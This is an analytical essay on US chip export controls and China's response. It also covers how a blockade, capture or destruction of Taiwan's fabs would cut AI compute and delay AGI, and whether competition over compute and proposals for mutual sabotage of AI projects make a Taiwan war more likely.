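Anthropic gains from export controls. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University notes that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models, and tighter chip supplies make those models harder to train and serve. Anthropic also needs scarce chips, so it benefits if fewer go to China. But it has given up some revenue for its position by ending sales in September 2025 to companies anywhere in the world with majority Chinese ownership. Epoch AI's data and Chinese executives' complaints also support its argument that compute matters, so that argument doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives.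 Its claim that a longer American lead would be used safely depends much more on trusting Anthropic and its competitors.

### Did the controls slow China or spur it?

Export controls have slowed China's chipmakers. Huawei's two main problems, losing access to TSMC's factories and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, both stem largely from American controls. In May, Anthropic cited an estimate that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much total compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. Smith (2026), in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, also finds that the controls are holding back Chinese AI.

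Even Chinese state media concede part of this. Xiang told the Global Times that the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time", and named advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). The Global Times usually emphasizes Chinese success, which makes the admission more credible. Xiang expects China to compete on cheap, practical AI instead.

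China's drive for self-reliance began before the controls. Anthropic points out that China launched its Made in China 2025 program and its national chip fund years before 2022. But the controls gave Huawei customers, which subsidies alone hadn't done. As long as Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's chips, most had little reason to accept Huawei's weaker hardware and less mature software. Parekh observes that Huawei, which Trump tried to cripple in his first term, is now at the center of China's AI industry. The halt in H200 sales will probably help it further, since companies that had planned to run their models on H200s now need an alternative.

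DeepSeek provides evidence for both sides. Developers can run its V4-Pro model on several Huawei systems using free software, and Huawei chips already handle much of the traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, so part of what Huang feared has happened. But according to US government and media reports that Anthropic cites, DeepSeek trained the model it had released by May on banned American chips. Its experience shows that Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's for serving users, but gives little reason to think they can yet replace them for frontier training.

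Scarcity may also have made Chinese labs more efficient. Anthropic replies that a lab with fewer chips can run fewer of the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Both can be true, because labs short of chips put more effort into efficiency but have less compute to test ideas. To offset a rise in the American advantage from 7 times to 12 times, Chinese labs would have to get about 70 percent more out of each chip than they otherwise would, without American labs making the same gain.

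The second condition is harder to meet because Chinese labs publish so much of their work. American labs can apply a published method to many more chips than Chinese labs can. If controls spur Chinese labs to find more efficient methods, the controls could therefore help American labs reach AGI sooner.

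## What would an invasion of Taiwan do to the supply of compute?

An invasion of Taiwan would probably cut off about nine-tenths of the world's new AI chips, and recovery could take years. The chips already in data centers would keep running, so AI progress would slow sharply but not stop. The United States would probably keep a large lead in compute for at least the first few years, because Chinese factories make too few AI chips to close the gap quickly. The effect on when AGI arrives is much harder to estimate, but a three-year loss of supply might delay AGI by one to two and a half years.

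### What the rest of the world could make

TSMC does about 90 percent of both advanced fabrication and advanced packaging, and it has had to send even the AI chips it makes in Arizona to Taiwan for packaging. Taiwan also supplies much of the hardware used with the chips. Nvidia's new Vera Rubin platform relies on 150 Taiwanese suppliers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*.

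TSMC's Arizona site is the most important alternative. The company plans to invest $265 billion there, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) counts 12 planned fabs and packaging plants. Only one makes chips so far. The dates below come mainly from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). The equipment dates are from Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026), and the packaging date is from Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026).

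| Arizona plant | Generation | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4-nanometer | In mass production since late 2024 |
| Second fab | 3-nanometer | Equipment due this quarter, mass production in the second half of 2027 |
| Third fab | 2-nanometer | Equipment due in September 2027, mass production by the end of the decade |
| Fifth fab | Not announced | Construction began on December 4 |
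| First packaging plant | – | In early construction, reportedly opening by 2028 |

TSMC's first Arizona fab could supply roughly 11 million H100e a year if it made 20,000 wafers a month and used all of them for AI chips. TSMC says the Arizona site will produce "tens of thousands" of wafers a month. The fab is suited to making processors for Nvidia's B300, which uses a 4-nanometer process. A wafer has room for about 60 processors of that size. If two-thirds of them work and each B300 needs two, one wafer yields about 20 B300s, or roughly 45 H100e. But the fab also makes more than 100 million chips a year for Apple, and until Arizona has a packaging plant, most of the fab's AI processors could not be packaged.

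Packaging is therefore the tighter limit. TSMC has 11 advanced packaging plants in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, and one of them should be able to handle more than 40,000 wafers a month by late 2026. Intel also sells advanced packaging, but in 2025 its factories earned only $307 million from outside customers, mostly for packaging, while TSMC's total revenue was $122 billion.

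Intel's newest fab, which is also in Arizona, can probably process about 40,000 wafers a month once it is fully running. Tom's Hardware estimates that TSMC will reach about 90,000 a month by the end of 2026 for its 2-nanometer generation alone, all of it in Taiwan. Samsung makes advanced processors and high-bandwidth memory and can package them, so in principle it could produce a whole AI chip without Taiwan, but it has only 6 percent of the contract chipmaking market. Neither Intel nor Samsung could make Nvidia's existing designs without adapting them to its own process, which takes years, so their spare capacity would matter more in the third year of a war than in the first.

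Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking capacity should fall, but slowly. The research firm TrendForce expected it to drop from 71 percent in 2021 to 58 percent by 2030, with the US share rising above 20 percent, according to I-Connect007's *U.S. to Hold Over 20% of Advanced Semiconductor Capacity by 2030*. (Taiwan's shares here are lower than 90 percent because they include less advanced chips.) That forecast came before TSMC's latest $100 billion pledge, so it may be too low for the US. Trump expects half of chip manufacturing to be in the US by 2029, which looks unrealistic given the dates in the table. TSMC is also still expanding in Taiwan, where it is building 13 of its 25 new plants in 2026, according to IntelliNews' *Taiwan's TSMC building 25 chip and packaging plants this year* (2026).

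### Blockade, capture or destruction

The damage to the chip supply depends on what happens to the fabs. The recovery times below are rough estimates, based on how long it takes to make chips and build fabs.

| Case | What stops | How soon | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | Chip exports, and imports of fuel, memory and chemicals | Exports at once, fabs within weeks or months | Several months after the blockade ends |
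| China captures working fabs | Foreign orders, parts and expert help | Within days or weeks | Possibly never under Chinese control |
| Fabs destroyed or disabled | All production in Taiwan | At once | 3 to 4 years for the first new fabs, longer for the old volume |

#### A blockade

A full blockade would stop deliveries before it stopped production at the fabs. Finished chips couldn't leave Taiwan, and memory from Korea and processors made in Arizona couldn't reach the packaging plants there. Rhodium Group says the disruption would be immediate and hard to reverse, even without any fighting.

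The fabs would run until they lacked electricity or some essential material. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, including natural gas for its power stations. Gas is hard to store, so a complete blockade would probably cause shortages within weeks. The government could keep the fabs running longer by cutting power to other users, but there would be little point if the chips couldn't be shipped.

The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 is a much milder precedent. It disrupted a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas and raised gas prices in Europe and Asia by about 70 percent, according to Epoch AI's *War in Iran and AI*. Epoch didn't expect even a long conflict there to matter much for AI, unless it escalated dramatically. Chipmakers can afford expensive gas because energy is a small part of what a chip is worth, but they can't operate if the gas supply is cut off.

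If the blockade ended with the fabs undamaged, exports of finished stock could resume at once. New chips would take longer, because TSMC would have to restart its lines and an AI chip ships about sixteen weeks after its processor is fabricated. A one-month blockade could therefore deprive buyers of several months of normal supply. A partial blockade that let some cargo planes through would do much less harm, because chips are small and valuable enough to ship by air.

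#### Captured fabs

China might capture the fabs intact and still be unable to run them. A wafer goes through about 5,000 steps, and a missing chemical or a broken machine at one of them can stop the line. Many of the machines and materials come from the United States, Japan and Europe. ASML's lithography machines need spare parts and specialist engineers, and the Dutch government would almost certainly stop the company from sending either. China has no equivalent machines.

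TSMC's staff matter at least as much. The LessWrong essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* says that a small number of people reportedly hold some of TSMC's most important knowledge. They could flee, refuse to cooperate or deliberately work badly. Even willing engineers would struggle without the company's foreign suppliers. Nvidia and other American customers would stop sending designs, so China would need to adapt its own designs to TSMC's processes.

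China could still gain something. Older production lines depend less on ASML's best machines, so they might be easier to restart. Chinese engineers could study the equipment, and Huawei, which is short of high-bandwidth memory, could use what is waiting at the packaging plants. These gains would be small compared with TSMC's normal output, but they could matter to China because its current output is also small.

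China might get much more from the fabs through a settlement than by seizing them. The LessWrong essay suggests Beijing could blockade Taiwan or take some outlying islands, then offer to back down in exchange for looser export controls or access to TSMC's or ASML's technology. Foreign suppliers would then keep the fabs running, and China would get more compute than it has now. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* finds that without earlier investment in other fabs, the US generally has no good options after unification, whether peaceful or contested.

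#### Destroyed fabs

Either side could stop Taiwan's fabs without occupying the island. Stratechery points out that Chinese missiles could easily destroy them, and sabotage or a long power failure could do serious damage too. TSMC spreads its newest production over two cities so that an earthquake or power cut at one site doesn't affect the other, but this gives little protection against a war that covers the whole island.

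A new fab takes two to three years to build. Once the equipment is installed, getting the production line to work properly can take up to another year, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025). TSMC finished the structure of its second Arizona fab in 2025, but mass production isn't due until about two years later. Fabs already under construction would open sooner than new ones, but many of TSMC's best engineers and its main research center are in Taiwan, so losing the island could delay those fabs too.

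Estimates of the full recovery time vary widely. The LessWrong essay cites a report that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a discussion in which world microprocessor production falls to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years". Twenty months is plausible for matching TSMC's technology, particularly now that Intel and Samsung make 2-nanometer chips, but not for replacing its volume, since TSMC spent nearly $240 billion on new capacity over the past decade. Fifteen years looks too pessimistic today, because TSMC, Intel and Samsung all have advanced fabs outside Taiwan. A useful supply might return in three or four years, and the old volume perhaps several years after that.

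### What would keep running

A war would cut off new chips without removing existing ones. Developers had about 20 million H100e at the start of 2026, counting every chip sold. If that total would normally grow 3.3-fold in a year, it would gain 46 million and reach 66 million. If a war cut off 90 percent of the new chips, it would gain only 4.6 million and reach 24.6 million.

Newer figures change the estimates of both the chip stock and its growth rate. About 13 million of the 20 million H100e were new in 2025. If additions grow 2.5-fold a year, Epoch AI's latest rate for new chips, they would be about 33 million in 2026 and 83 million in 2027. The total would reach about 53 million at the end of 2026 and grow 2.6-fold in 2027, the same annual growth in capacity that Epoch AI reported in November in *AI chips*.

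| | War at the start of 2026 (older growth rate) | War at the start of 2027 (newer figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips already sold | 20 million H100e | 53 million |
| New chips in a normal year | 46 million | 83 million |
| Total after a normal year | 66 million | 136 million |
| Total if the war stops 90% of new chips | 24.6 million | 61 million |

In the newer example, the world would end 2027 with less than half the compute expected, but still 15 percent more than it had at the start. A war in 2027 would leave the world with more than twice as much compute as a war in 2026.

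The 90 percent loss is an assumption. The first Arizona fab might make 11 million H100e, about 13 percent of the 83 million, so 90 percent looks reasonable if other companies could package the processors. If they couldn't, the loss would be closer to 100 percent until about 2028. A war in 2030 might eliminate a smaller share of the supply, since several more Arizona fabs and at least one packaging plant should be working by then.

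Data centers would also keep growing for a while after chip deliveries stopped. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, only 12 to 16 million were in use. If the same share of chips sold was not yet in use at the end of 2026, operators could install another 11 to 21 million H100e. Some of those chips would need servers or other parts from Taiwan, so operators might not get all of them working.

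The stock of working chips would eventually shrink as they wore out. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals because hardware lasts several years and new sales are so large. That makes sense in peacetime, but failures would start to matter after a few years with hardly any new chips. Nearly 90 percent of the chips in the 2027 example would be less than two years old, so most should last until new fabs opened, especially since owners would have strong reason to repair them.

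### Which country would gain?

An invasion of Taiwan would reduce the supply of compute to both countries. The United States would lose most of its new supply, though it would keep its existing data centers. China would still have its own chip factories, but it would lose its foreign supply, including most of the American chips that its companies rent abroad. The US government could cut off access to most of those rented chips within days, much faster than China could make replacements.

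Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of new AI compute, measured by chips' rated speed, according to Epoch AI. The Chinese government is considering a ban on local companies using foreign factories, including TSMC's, to make advanced chips. The Council on Foreign Relations takes this as a sign that Beijing expects to build its AI industry without Taiwan. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* argues that the US would be much more vulnerable to a disruption if China stopped relying on Taiwanese manufacturing first.

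Suppose the US has ten times as much compute as China, the American total stops growing, and the Chinese total doubles every year. China would catch up in about 3.3 years (log 10 / log 2). The next table varies these assumptions.

| Change | Time until China draws level |
|---|---|
| None | 3.3 years |
| The US starts with seven times as much | 2.8 years |
| Captured fabs let the Chinese total triple each year | 2.1 years |
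| Surviving fabs let the US total grow 20% a year | 4.5 years |
| A blockade of China limits its growth to 50% a year | 5.7 years |
| Both of the last two | 10 years |
| Strikes stop Chinese chip production | Never, while production is stopped |

The first row is too favorable to China, because it assumes that China's total compute doubles each year. Even doubling the output of its factories would be hard, and would add much less compute at first. If China has 10 percent of the 53 million H100e at the end of 2026, its total is about 5 million. Its factories made at most about 1.2 million in 2026, so they would have to quadruple their output immediately to double that total in a year.

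Suppose instead that Chinese factories make 1.2 million H100e in the first year of the war and double their output every year after that. The US has 72 percent of the world total, or about 38 million H100e, so China would need almost five years to catch up. It might take even longer. Epoch AI forecasts that without foreign memory, Huawei's output in 2028 would be about 1 percent of Nvidia's. That would be about 1.4 million H100e if Nvidia's output would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year. At the growth rate this implies, China would need about nine years to catch up, and most of the original American chips would have worn out by then.

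If American production preserved one-tenth of the normal supply for 2027, it would add about 8 million H100e, or roughly seven times China's own output. The US might not get all of it, but even half would widen the gap with China in the first year. Without packaging outside Taiwan, that advantage could shrink to almost nothing, so the packaging plant in Arizona may affect the balance more than another fab would.

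Attacks on fabs and data centers could shift the balance of compute toward either country. According to the LessWrong essay, Chinese chip production would probably survive fairly well unless the US bombed the fabs, which would risk a much larger war. China could also attack American fabs, perhaps with cyberattacks, and the US would probably retaliate. If nobody could make AI chips, the US would keep whatever advantage its existing stock gave it, so China would have more reason to attack American data centers. If the US had ten times as much compute as China, destroying half of the American stock would cut the time to parity in the simple example from 3.3 years to 2.3.

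A Chinese government would have to consider damage to its whole economy as well as to its compute supply, and that damage could be severe even if Chinese AI labs kept their chips. Epoch AI also traced semiconductors through tables of what each industry buys from the others and found China's economy 2.7 times as exposed to a supply shock as the US economy. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a US-China war over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6 percent of global output (Insurance Journal, 2026).

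### How much later would AGI arrive?

A war over Taiwan would almost certainly delay AGI if AGI were still several years away. The LessWrong essay argues that AI forecasters rarely include such a war in their timelines and should model it properly. The best available substitutes for such a model are the general models of compute and AI progress discussed earlier.

Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which the pace of progress is proportional to the growth rate of compute, gives the longer delay. Suppose a war starting in 2027 leaves the world with 8 million new H100e a year for three years. The total would rise from 53 million to about 77 million, which would normally take about five months. Three years of war would therefore produce only about five months of progress, a delay of just over two and a half years. In Gan's model, where AI helps speed up research, the delay is only 14 months (32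 months instead of 18) even if compute doesn't grow at all.

Neither figure is a forecast of what a real war would do, and there are several reasons to think the delay could be shorter:

- If AGI is only two or three years away, most of the chips it needs may already exist when a war begins.
- Labs could take over chips that now do other work. The five best-equipped American labs used less than half of the world's working compute at the end of 2025, so they could roughly double their share even if the total stayed the same. Doubling normally takes about nine months.
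- Recovery might be faster than it looks today. TSMC says that AI has already cut the time needed to check new machines and reach mass production by more than 20 percent, and better AI could help engineers adapt chip designs to other fabs.

The delay could also be longer. Armies would compete with AI labs for many of the same chips and engineers. A deep recession could leave labs without the money to pay for compute, even when owners could charge more for it. Neither calculation includes attacks on data centers, which would reduce the existing stock of compute. A ten-year recovery would also do far more damage than a three-year one.

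The delay therefore depends heavily on when the war starts. A war in 2027 might come just as labs had enough chips to automate their own research, in which case losing new supply could matter little. If that automation needs a hundred times today's compute, the same war could delay AGI by many years. Such forecasts go out of date quickly. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, an online essay about superintelligence (ASI), compared the destruction of Taiwan in March and November 2026, and by December both dates had passed without a war.

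### Would scarcity ease the race?

A chip shortage would slow AI progress, but it wouldn't necessarily help safety researchers. They need chips too, and they would have to compete with capability researchers and the military for a supply that had almost stopped growing. Labs would also find it harder to replace any chips they moved to safety work. Still, slower progress would give people more time to study existing models, which doesn't always take much compute.

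The US would have a stronger reason to use its lead quickly. In peacetime its compute grows along with China's, but in a war it would almost stop growing while Chinese factories kept making chips. American officials could decide to build superintelligence before China caught up, even though, based on the figures above, that would probably take China years. They might also fear that an attack would destroy American data centers before they could be used.

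A commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* worries that losing Taiwan could leave the US and China with about the same amount of compute, so that neither side's leading company would have a lead it could use to fix a misaligned AI. The two countries could eventually reach parity, but this is unlikely in the first year or two unless the US also lost much of its existing compute. At the start of a war, the US might have more time to spare, because China would lose access to rented chips and probably to American models that its labs could distill.

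The US might not use that time for safety, because a war would greatly increase enmity. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if the lead grew by half but enmity doubled, the leader's level of safety would fall by a quarter. Governments at war would also be less willing to share information about dangerous models or let the other side inspect their data centers.

The LessWrong essay describes an especially dangerous possibility, in which leaders realize during the war how powerful AGI could be. They might start secret crash programs, attack each other's fabs and data centers, and leave little room for safety research. The same attacks could delay AGI for years if both sides did enough damage. A shortage on both sides would reduce each side's fear that the other was about to pull ahead, but only if each could see that the other's fabs had stopped. That would be hard to confirm during a war,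 with both governments hiding what they had left.

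## Does the competition for compute make a war over Taiwan more likely?

The competition for compute probably makes a war over Taiwan a little more likely, but Beijing's main reasons for wanting the island are political and much older than AI. Chinese leaders would start a war mainly to stop American AI only if they held several beliefs that they don't seem to hold today. US officials think an invasion before 2028 is unlikely and worry more about the years after that.

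### The silicon shield

Many people believe that Taiwan's chip factories protect it from attack. ZDNet Korea credits Craig Addison with proposing this idea, the "silicon shield", in 2000. The argument is that China needs Taiwan's chips, so a war would badly hurt its economy, and that the United States and its allies need them too, so they would help defend the island.

*The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) argues that Taiwan's fabs would be of little use to an invader, who couldn't capture the foreign machines and materials they need. If the fabs could run on Taiwanese inputs alone, the paper argues, they would invite an invasion, because China could seize them and jump to the front of the industry. Ukraine's farmland and gas, by contrast, are useful to whoever holds the territory.

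This is a good reason not to invade Taiwan for its fabs. But it wouldn't deter a government that wanted to deny the chips to a rival, since wrecked fabs would serve that purpose just as well.

#### What export controls do to it

Export controls weaken China's reason to spare the fabs. Chinese companies can't freely buy the best AI chips made in Taiwan, and since November 2026 Washington has been trying to stop them from renting those chips abroad. Pham and Scholten cite the political scientist Dale Copeland's theory that trade prevents war only while leaders expect the trade to continue. Under this theory, a country that depends on imports may fight if it expects to lose them.

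But the controls have removed only part of China's stake. They cover advanced chips, while Chinese industry uses semiconductors of every kind. Epoch AI's figures suggest a chip shortage would hurt China's economy much more than America's.

Stratechery recommends letting Huawei and other Chinese companies order chips from TSMC again, while banning sales of chipmaking machines to Chinese fabs. China would then have more to lose from a war, but the US would give up much of its lead in compute. Beijing might not accept the offer, since it is considering a ban on using foreign fabs for advanced chips. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that a government planning to seize TSMC's fabs would be unlikely to prepare to do without them. That seems right, but if China stops using TSMC, it will also have less to lose if a war destroys the fabs.

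#### What Arizona does to it

As TSMC moves production to Arizona, the US will have less reason to defend Taiwan, and China will gain less by cutting off the island's chips. How this affects the risk of war depends on China's goal. If China wants Taiwan for political reasons, an attack will be more tempting in the 2030s, when the US has less at stake there. But China has more reason to attack before the Arizona plants are ready if its goal is to slow American AI.

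Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, worry about the second possibility. They doubt that the US can become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030, and the current construction schedule supports that doubt.

For now, AI has given the US more reason to defend Taiwan. An opinion piece in The Wall Street Journal, *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance* (2026), urged Trump not to treat the island as a bargaining chip at his May summit with Xi. In January the US and its partners formalized the Pax Silica Declaration on chip supply chains, which the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* expects to deepen American and Taiwanese dependence on each other. American interest in Taiwan also predates the island's chip industry, as Templeman and Mastro point out in *Deepening US-Taiwan Cooperation through Semiconductors*, and wouldn't vanish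 without it.

A stronger American commitment helps deter an attack, but it would also make a large war more likely if deterrence failed. Taiwan can reduce its reliance on that commitment by making itself harder to invade. In June, David Feith, a former White House official, said that Taiwan's role in AI was irreplaceable for the foreseeable future, but that underinvestment in asymmetric defense (cheap weapons that work against a larger enemy) would be a concern (Fan, 2026, *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*). Taiwan is now counting on drone swarms as well as chips for its security (Campbell, 2026, *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield*). Drones would be useful to Taiwan whether China wanted to capture the fabs or destroy them.

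### Would China attack to stop American AGI?

A government starts a preventive war because it expects to be worse off if it waits. To attack Taiwan for this reason, Chinese leaders would have to believe four things:

1. AGI is near.
2. It would give the United States a decisive advantage.
3. Losing Taiwan's chips would prevent this, or delay it long enough for China to catch up.
4. The benefit would be worth the cost of a war.

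Fear of American AI could lead China to attack Taiwan even if that fear wouldn't justify a war by itself. Suppose Chinese leaders put the harm from a war at 100 and the value of gaining Taiwan at 90, so they stay at peace. Then they come to believe there is a 20 percent chance that American AGI will leave China at Washington's mercy, which they count as a loss of 300. If they think cutting off Taiwan's chips has a 25 percent chance of preventing that, attacking becomes worth another 0.2 × 0.25 × 300 = 15. This is far less than the harm from the war, but it raises the value of attacking to 105, which is enough to change their decision. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the competition for compute matters most if Beijing is already close to war for other reasons.

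#### Near and decisive?

Outsiders don't know how soon Chinese leaders expect AGI. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick say it is debatable whether Xi thinks AGI is imminent, and note that China seems to be concentrating on practical uses of AI such as robotics. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, says influential people in China seem more skeptical than Americans that today's kind of language model can be developed into superintelligence. Chinese views could change quickly if American models keep improving at their recent pace.

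Even leaders who expect AGI soon might not expect it to be decisive. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI wouldn't overturn nuclear deterrence. An attacker would have to disable nearly all of its enemy's nuclear weapons in a strike it could never fully rehearse, against an enemy that could use decoys and keep its systems off any network. Fearon makes a strong case that AGI wouldn't let the US safely invade China. But Chinese leaders might also fear economic decline or political subversion, and his argument is less reassuring about those.

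Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that what matters for war is what leaders believe. A RAND paper quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) finds that the risk of preventive attack is highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth, decisive military power and a lasting advantage for whoever gets it first. Mueller suggests that Beijing might instead be content to let the Americans develop AGI first, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use.

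American policy affects how attractive that plan looks. Distillation, rented chips and stolen models all help China follow the US closely. If the US closes them off, it can slow down more safely, but China has more reason to fear falling permanently behind.

#### Could losing Taiwan's chips prevent it?

The closer AGI is, the less China could do to stop it by attacking Taiwan, because more of the necessary chips would already be in American data centers. If AGI were ten years away, a war could delay it for longer, but Chinese leaders would have much less reason to feel threatened.

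Stratechery argues that if the US alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to take TSMC "off of the board". But by then the US would already have enough chips to run that AI, so China would have to act earlier, when it was less sure that an attack was necessary. The most dangerous period might be a few years before AGI, if Chinese leaders could see it coming but the US still needed many more chips to build it.

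#### Would it be worth a war?

An attack could bring about what China feared, because the US government might respond with a crash program to build AGI, and China would face it with a damaged economy. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also mention China's weak property market, its unemployed young people and doubts about its army's readiness. These problems would discourage a war over Taiwan whatever the reason for it.

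Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that a preventive war over AGI is unlikely. They find that a country with AGI would be more likely to attack to protect its monopoly than a rival would be to attack to prevent one. So if the US got AGI first, it could be more likely than China to launch a preventive attack.

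### Beijing's older reasons

Beijing wanted control of Taiwan long before large language models existed. The Council on Foreign Relations says that Xi has tied his legacy to bringing the island under Communist Party rule in his lifetime, and that China's interest in unification doesn't depend on any economic benefit. In May, according to Chinese state media, Xi called Taiwan "the most important issue in China-U.S. relations".

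Political events could cause a crisis over Taiwan regardless of what happens in AI. The Communist Party holds its next congress in late 2027, possibly Xi's last as leader, and both Taiwan and the US elect presidents in 2028. Beijing has been combining friendly offers to Taiwan's opposition politicians with large military drills around the island, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chapter 11 Taiwan* (2025). Large majorities of Taiwanese still oppose unification. If Beijing loses hope of persuading them, it will have a stronger reason to use force, even if TSMC moves all its fabs to Arizona.

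### Slowing a rival without an invasion

China has less drastic ways to slow American AI, such as blockading Taiwan. Its frequent exercises there could make a blockade easier to start quickly, according to the LessWrong essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*. Beijing could offer to lift the blockade in return for concessions, but a blockade could still lead to war if the US tried to break it by force.

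Bans on mineral exports are much less dangerous. China has already used gallium and rare earths this way, and it can easily reverse a ban. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick warn that this leverage may shrink. If other countries build their own refineries, they will be safer from such bans, but Beijing will have fewer options short of force.

#### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would sabotage any country's attempt to dominate the world through superintelligence, because everyone would be in danger if the country lost control of its AI, and its rivals would be at its mercy if it kept control. The paper calls this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

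They imagine a ladder of increasingly serious measures:

1. Spying on the project.
2. Secretly corrupting its training runs or making its chips fail more often.
3. Openly attacking the data centers' computers, cooling or power supply by cyberattack.
4. Bombing the data centers or their power plants.
5. Threatening or attacking targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think a country couldn't protect itself well enough to escape this threat. An underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and spies and hackers could still get in. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to agree on what each step means, allow inspections and avoid fortifying data centers. They also want data centers built far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

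China would lose less by using sabotage to slow American AI than by fighting a war over Taiwan. Sabotage could also disable chips that are already running, which a blockade can't do. If Chinese leaders thought sabotage would work, they would have less reason to attack Taiwan over AI.

Delaney breaks the proposal into three claims and estimates how likely each one is if the earlier ones hold.

| Claim | Probability |
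|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the US alone builds superintelligence | 70% |
| China then delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack | 60% |
| The US backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these gives a 25 percent chance that the standoff works as described. The same numbers imply a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the US doesn't back down, which is the outcome most likely to end in a major war. These are one researcher's rough judgments, but they suggest that the threat of sabotage could be about two-thirds as likely to fail dangerously as to succeed.

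AI progress also has no clear point at which sabotage becomes justified. The US could add chips and improve its models so gradually that China never has an obvious moment to act. Delaney answers that uncertainty about where that point lies can be a deterrent, and that China could start with small attacks and leave time to negotiate. But each side might misjudge how far the other is willing to go.

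Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect sabotage to slow AI development, not stop it permanently. They warn that better protection against hackers and saboteurs could leave missile strikes as the only credible threat, which would be much more dangerous. Strikes on data centers have a precedent, since Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but an attack on data centers in the US by another nuclear power would be a far greater escalation.

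In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) uses game theory to argue that accumulating risks, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes relying on mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favor making the AI industry resilient enough to keep working after an attack.

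Resilience is close to the opposite of the vulnerability that MAIM requires. It seems the better approach for chip supply, because China would gain less by attacking Taiwan if fabs were spread across several countries. But resilience has to cover the whole supply chain, because if American labs protect only their data centers, Taiwan's fabs become the easier target.

### How likely is a war?

Most official US assessments in 2026 have considered a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2027 unlikely. The table uses Reuters' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026), the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026), The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026) and the Taipei Times' *Strait war risk exaggerated* (2026).

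| Date | Who | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | The Pentagon | China is preparing to be able to win a war for Taiwan by 2027 and is refining "brute force" options |
| March 18, 2026 | US intelligence agencies | China does not plan to invade in 2027 and has no "fixed timeline" for unification |
| October 1, 2026 | US officials, speaking to Reuters | An invasion before 2028 is unlikely |
| October 8, 2026 | US diplomat Michael DeSombre | Investors overestimate the chance of a conflict by next year |

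The Pentagon's view is compatible with the others, because a country can prepare for a war without planning to start one. The intelligence agencies also said that Chinese officials see an invasion as "extremely challenging" with "a high risk of failure". DeSombre's remark is weaker evidence, since a diplomat has good reason to calm investors. Liu (2026) also argues in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war* that many observers exaggerate the danger.

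The officials who spoke to Reuters gave two main reasons for expecting no invasion before 2028, neither of which involves compute. Anti-corruption purges have set back China's military, and Beijing hopes that Taiwan's 2028 election will go its way. They think force could become more likely afterward if the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) wins again, especially under President Lai Ching-te. The DPP made large gains in the 2026 local elections but failed to unseat opposition incumbents in key cities (Ha, 2026, *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*), so the 2028 result is hard to predict. In November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission warned that the risk in the Taiwan Strait would rise over the next two years, the Epoch Times' Taiwan edition reported.

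The LessWrong essay cites odds from the forecasting site Manifold of 22 percent for an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37 percent for one before 2030. The odds date from mid-June 2026 at the latest, since the essay gives Xi's age as 72. Its author thought 22 percent was a bit high and had bet against it. If no invasion happens by the end of 2027, the odds imply a 19 percent chance in the next two years (15 ÷ 78), or about 10 percent a year. A blockade probably wouldn't count as an invasion, so the chance of some serious conflict is higher.

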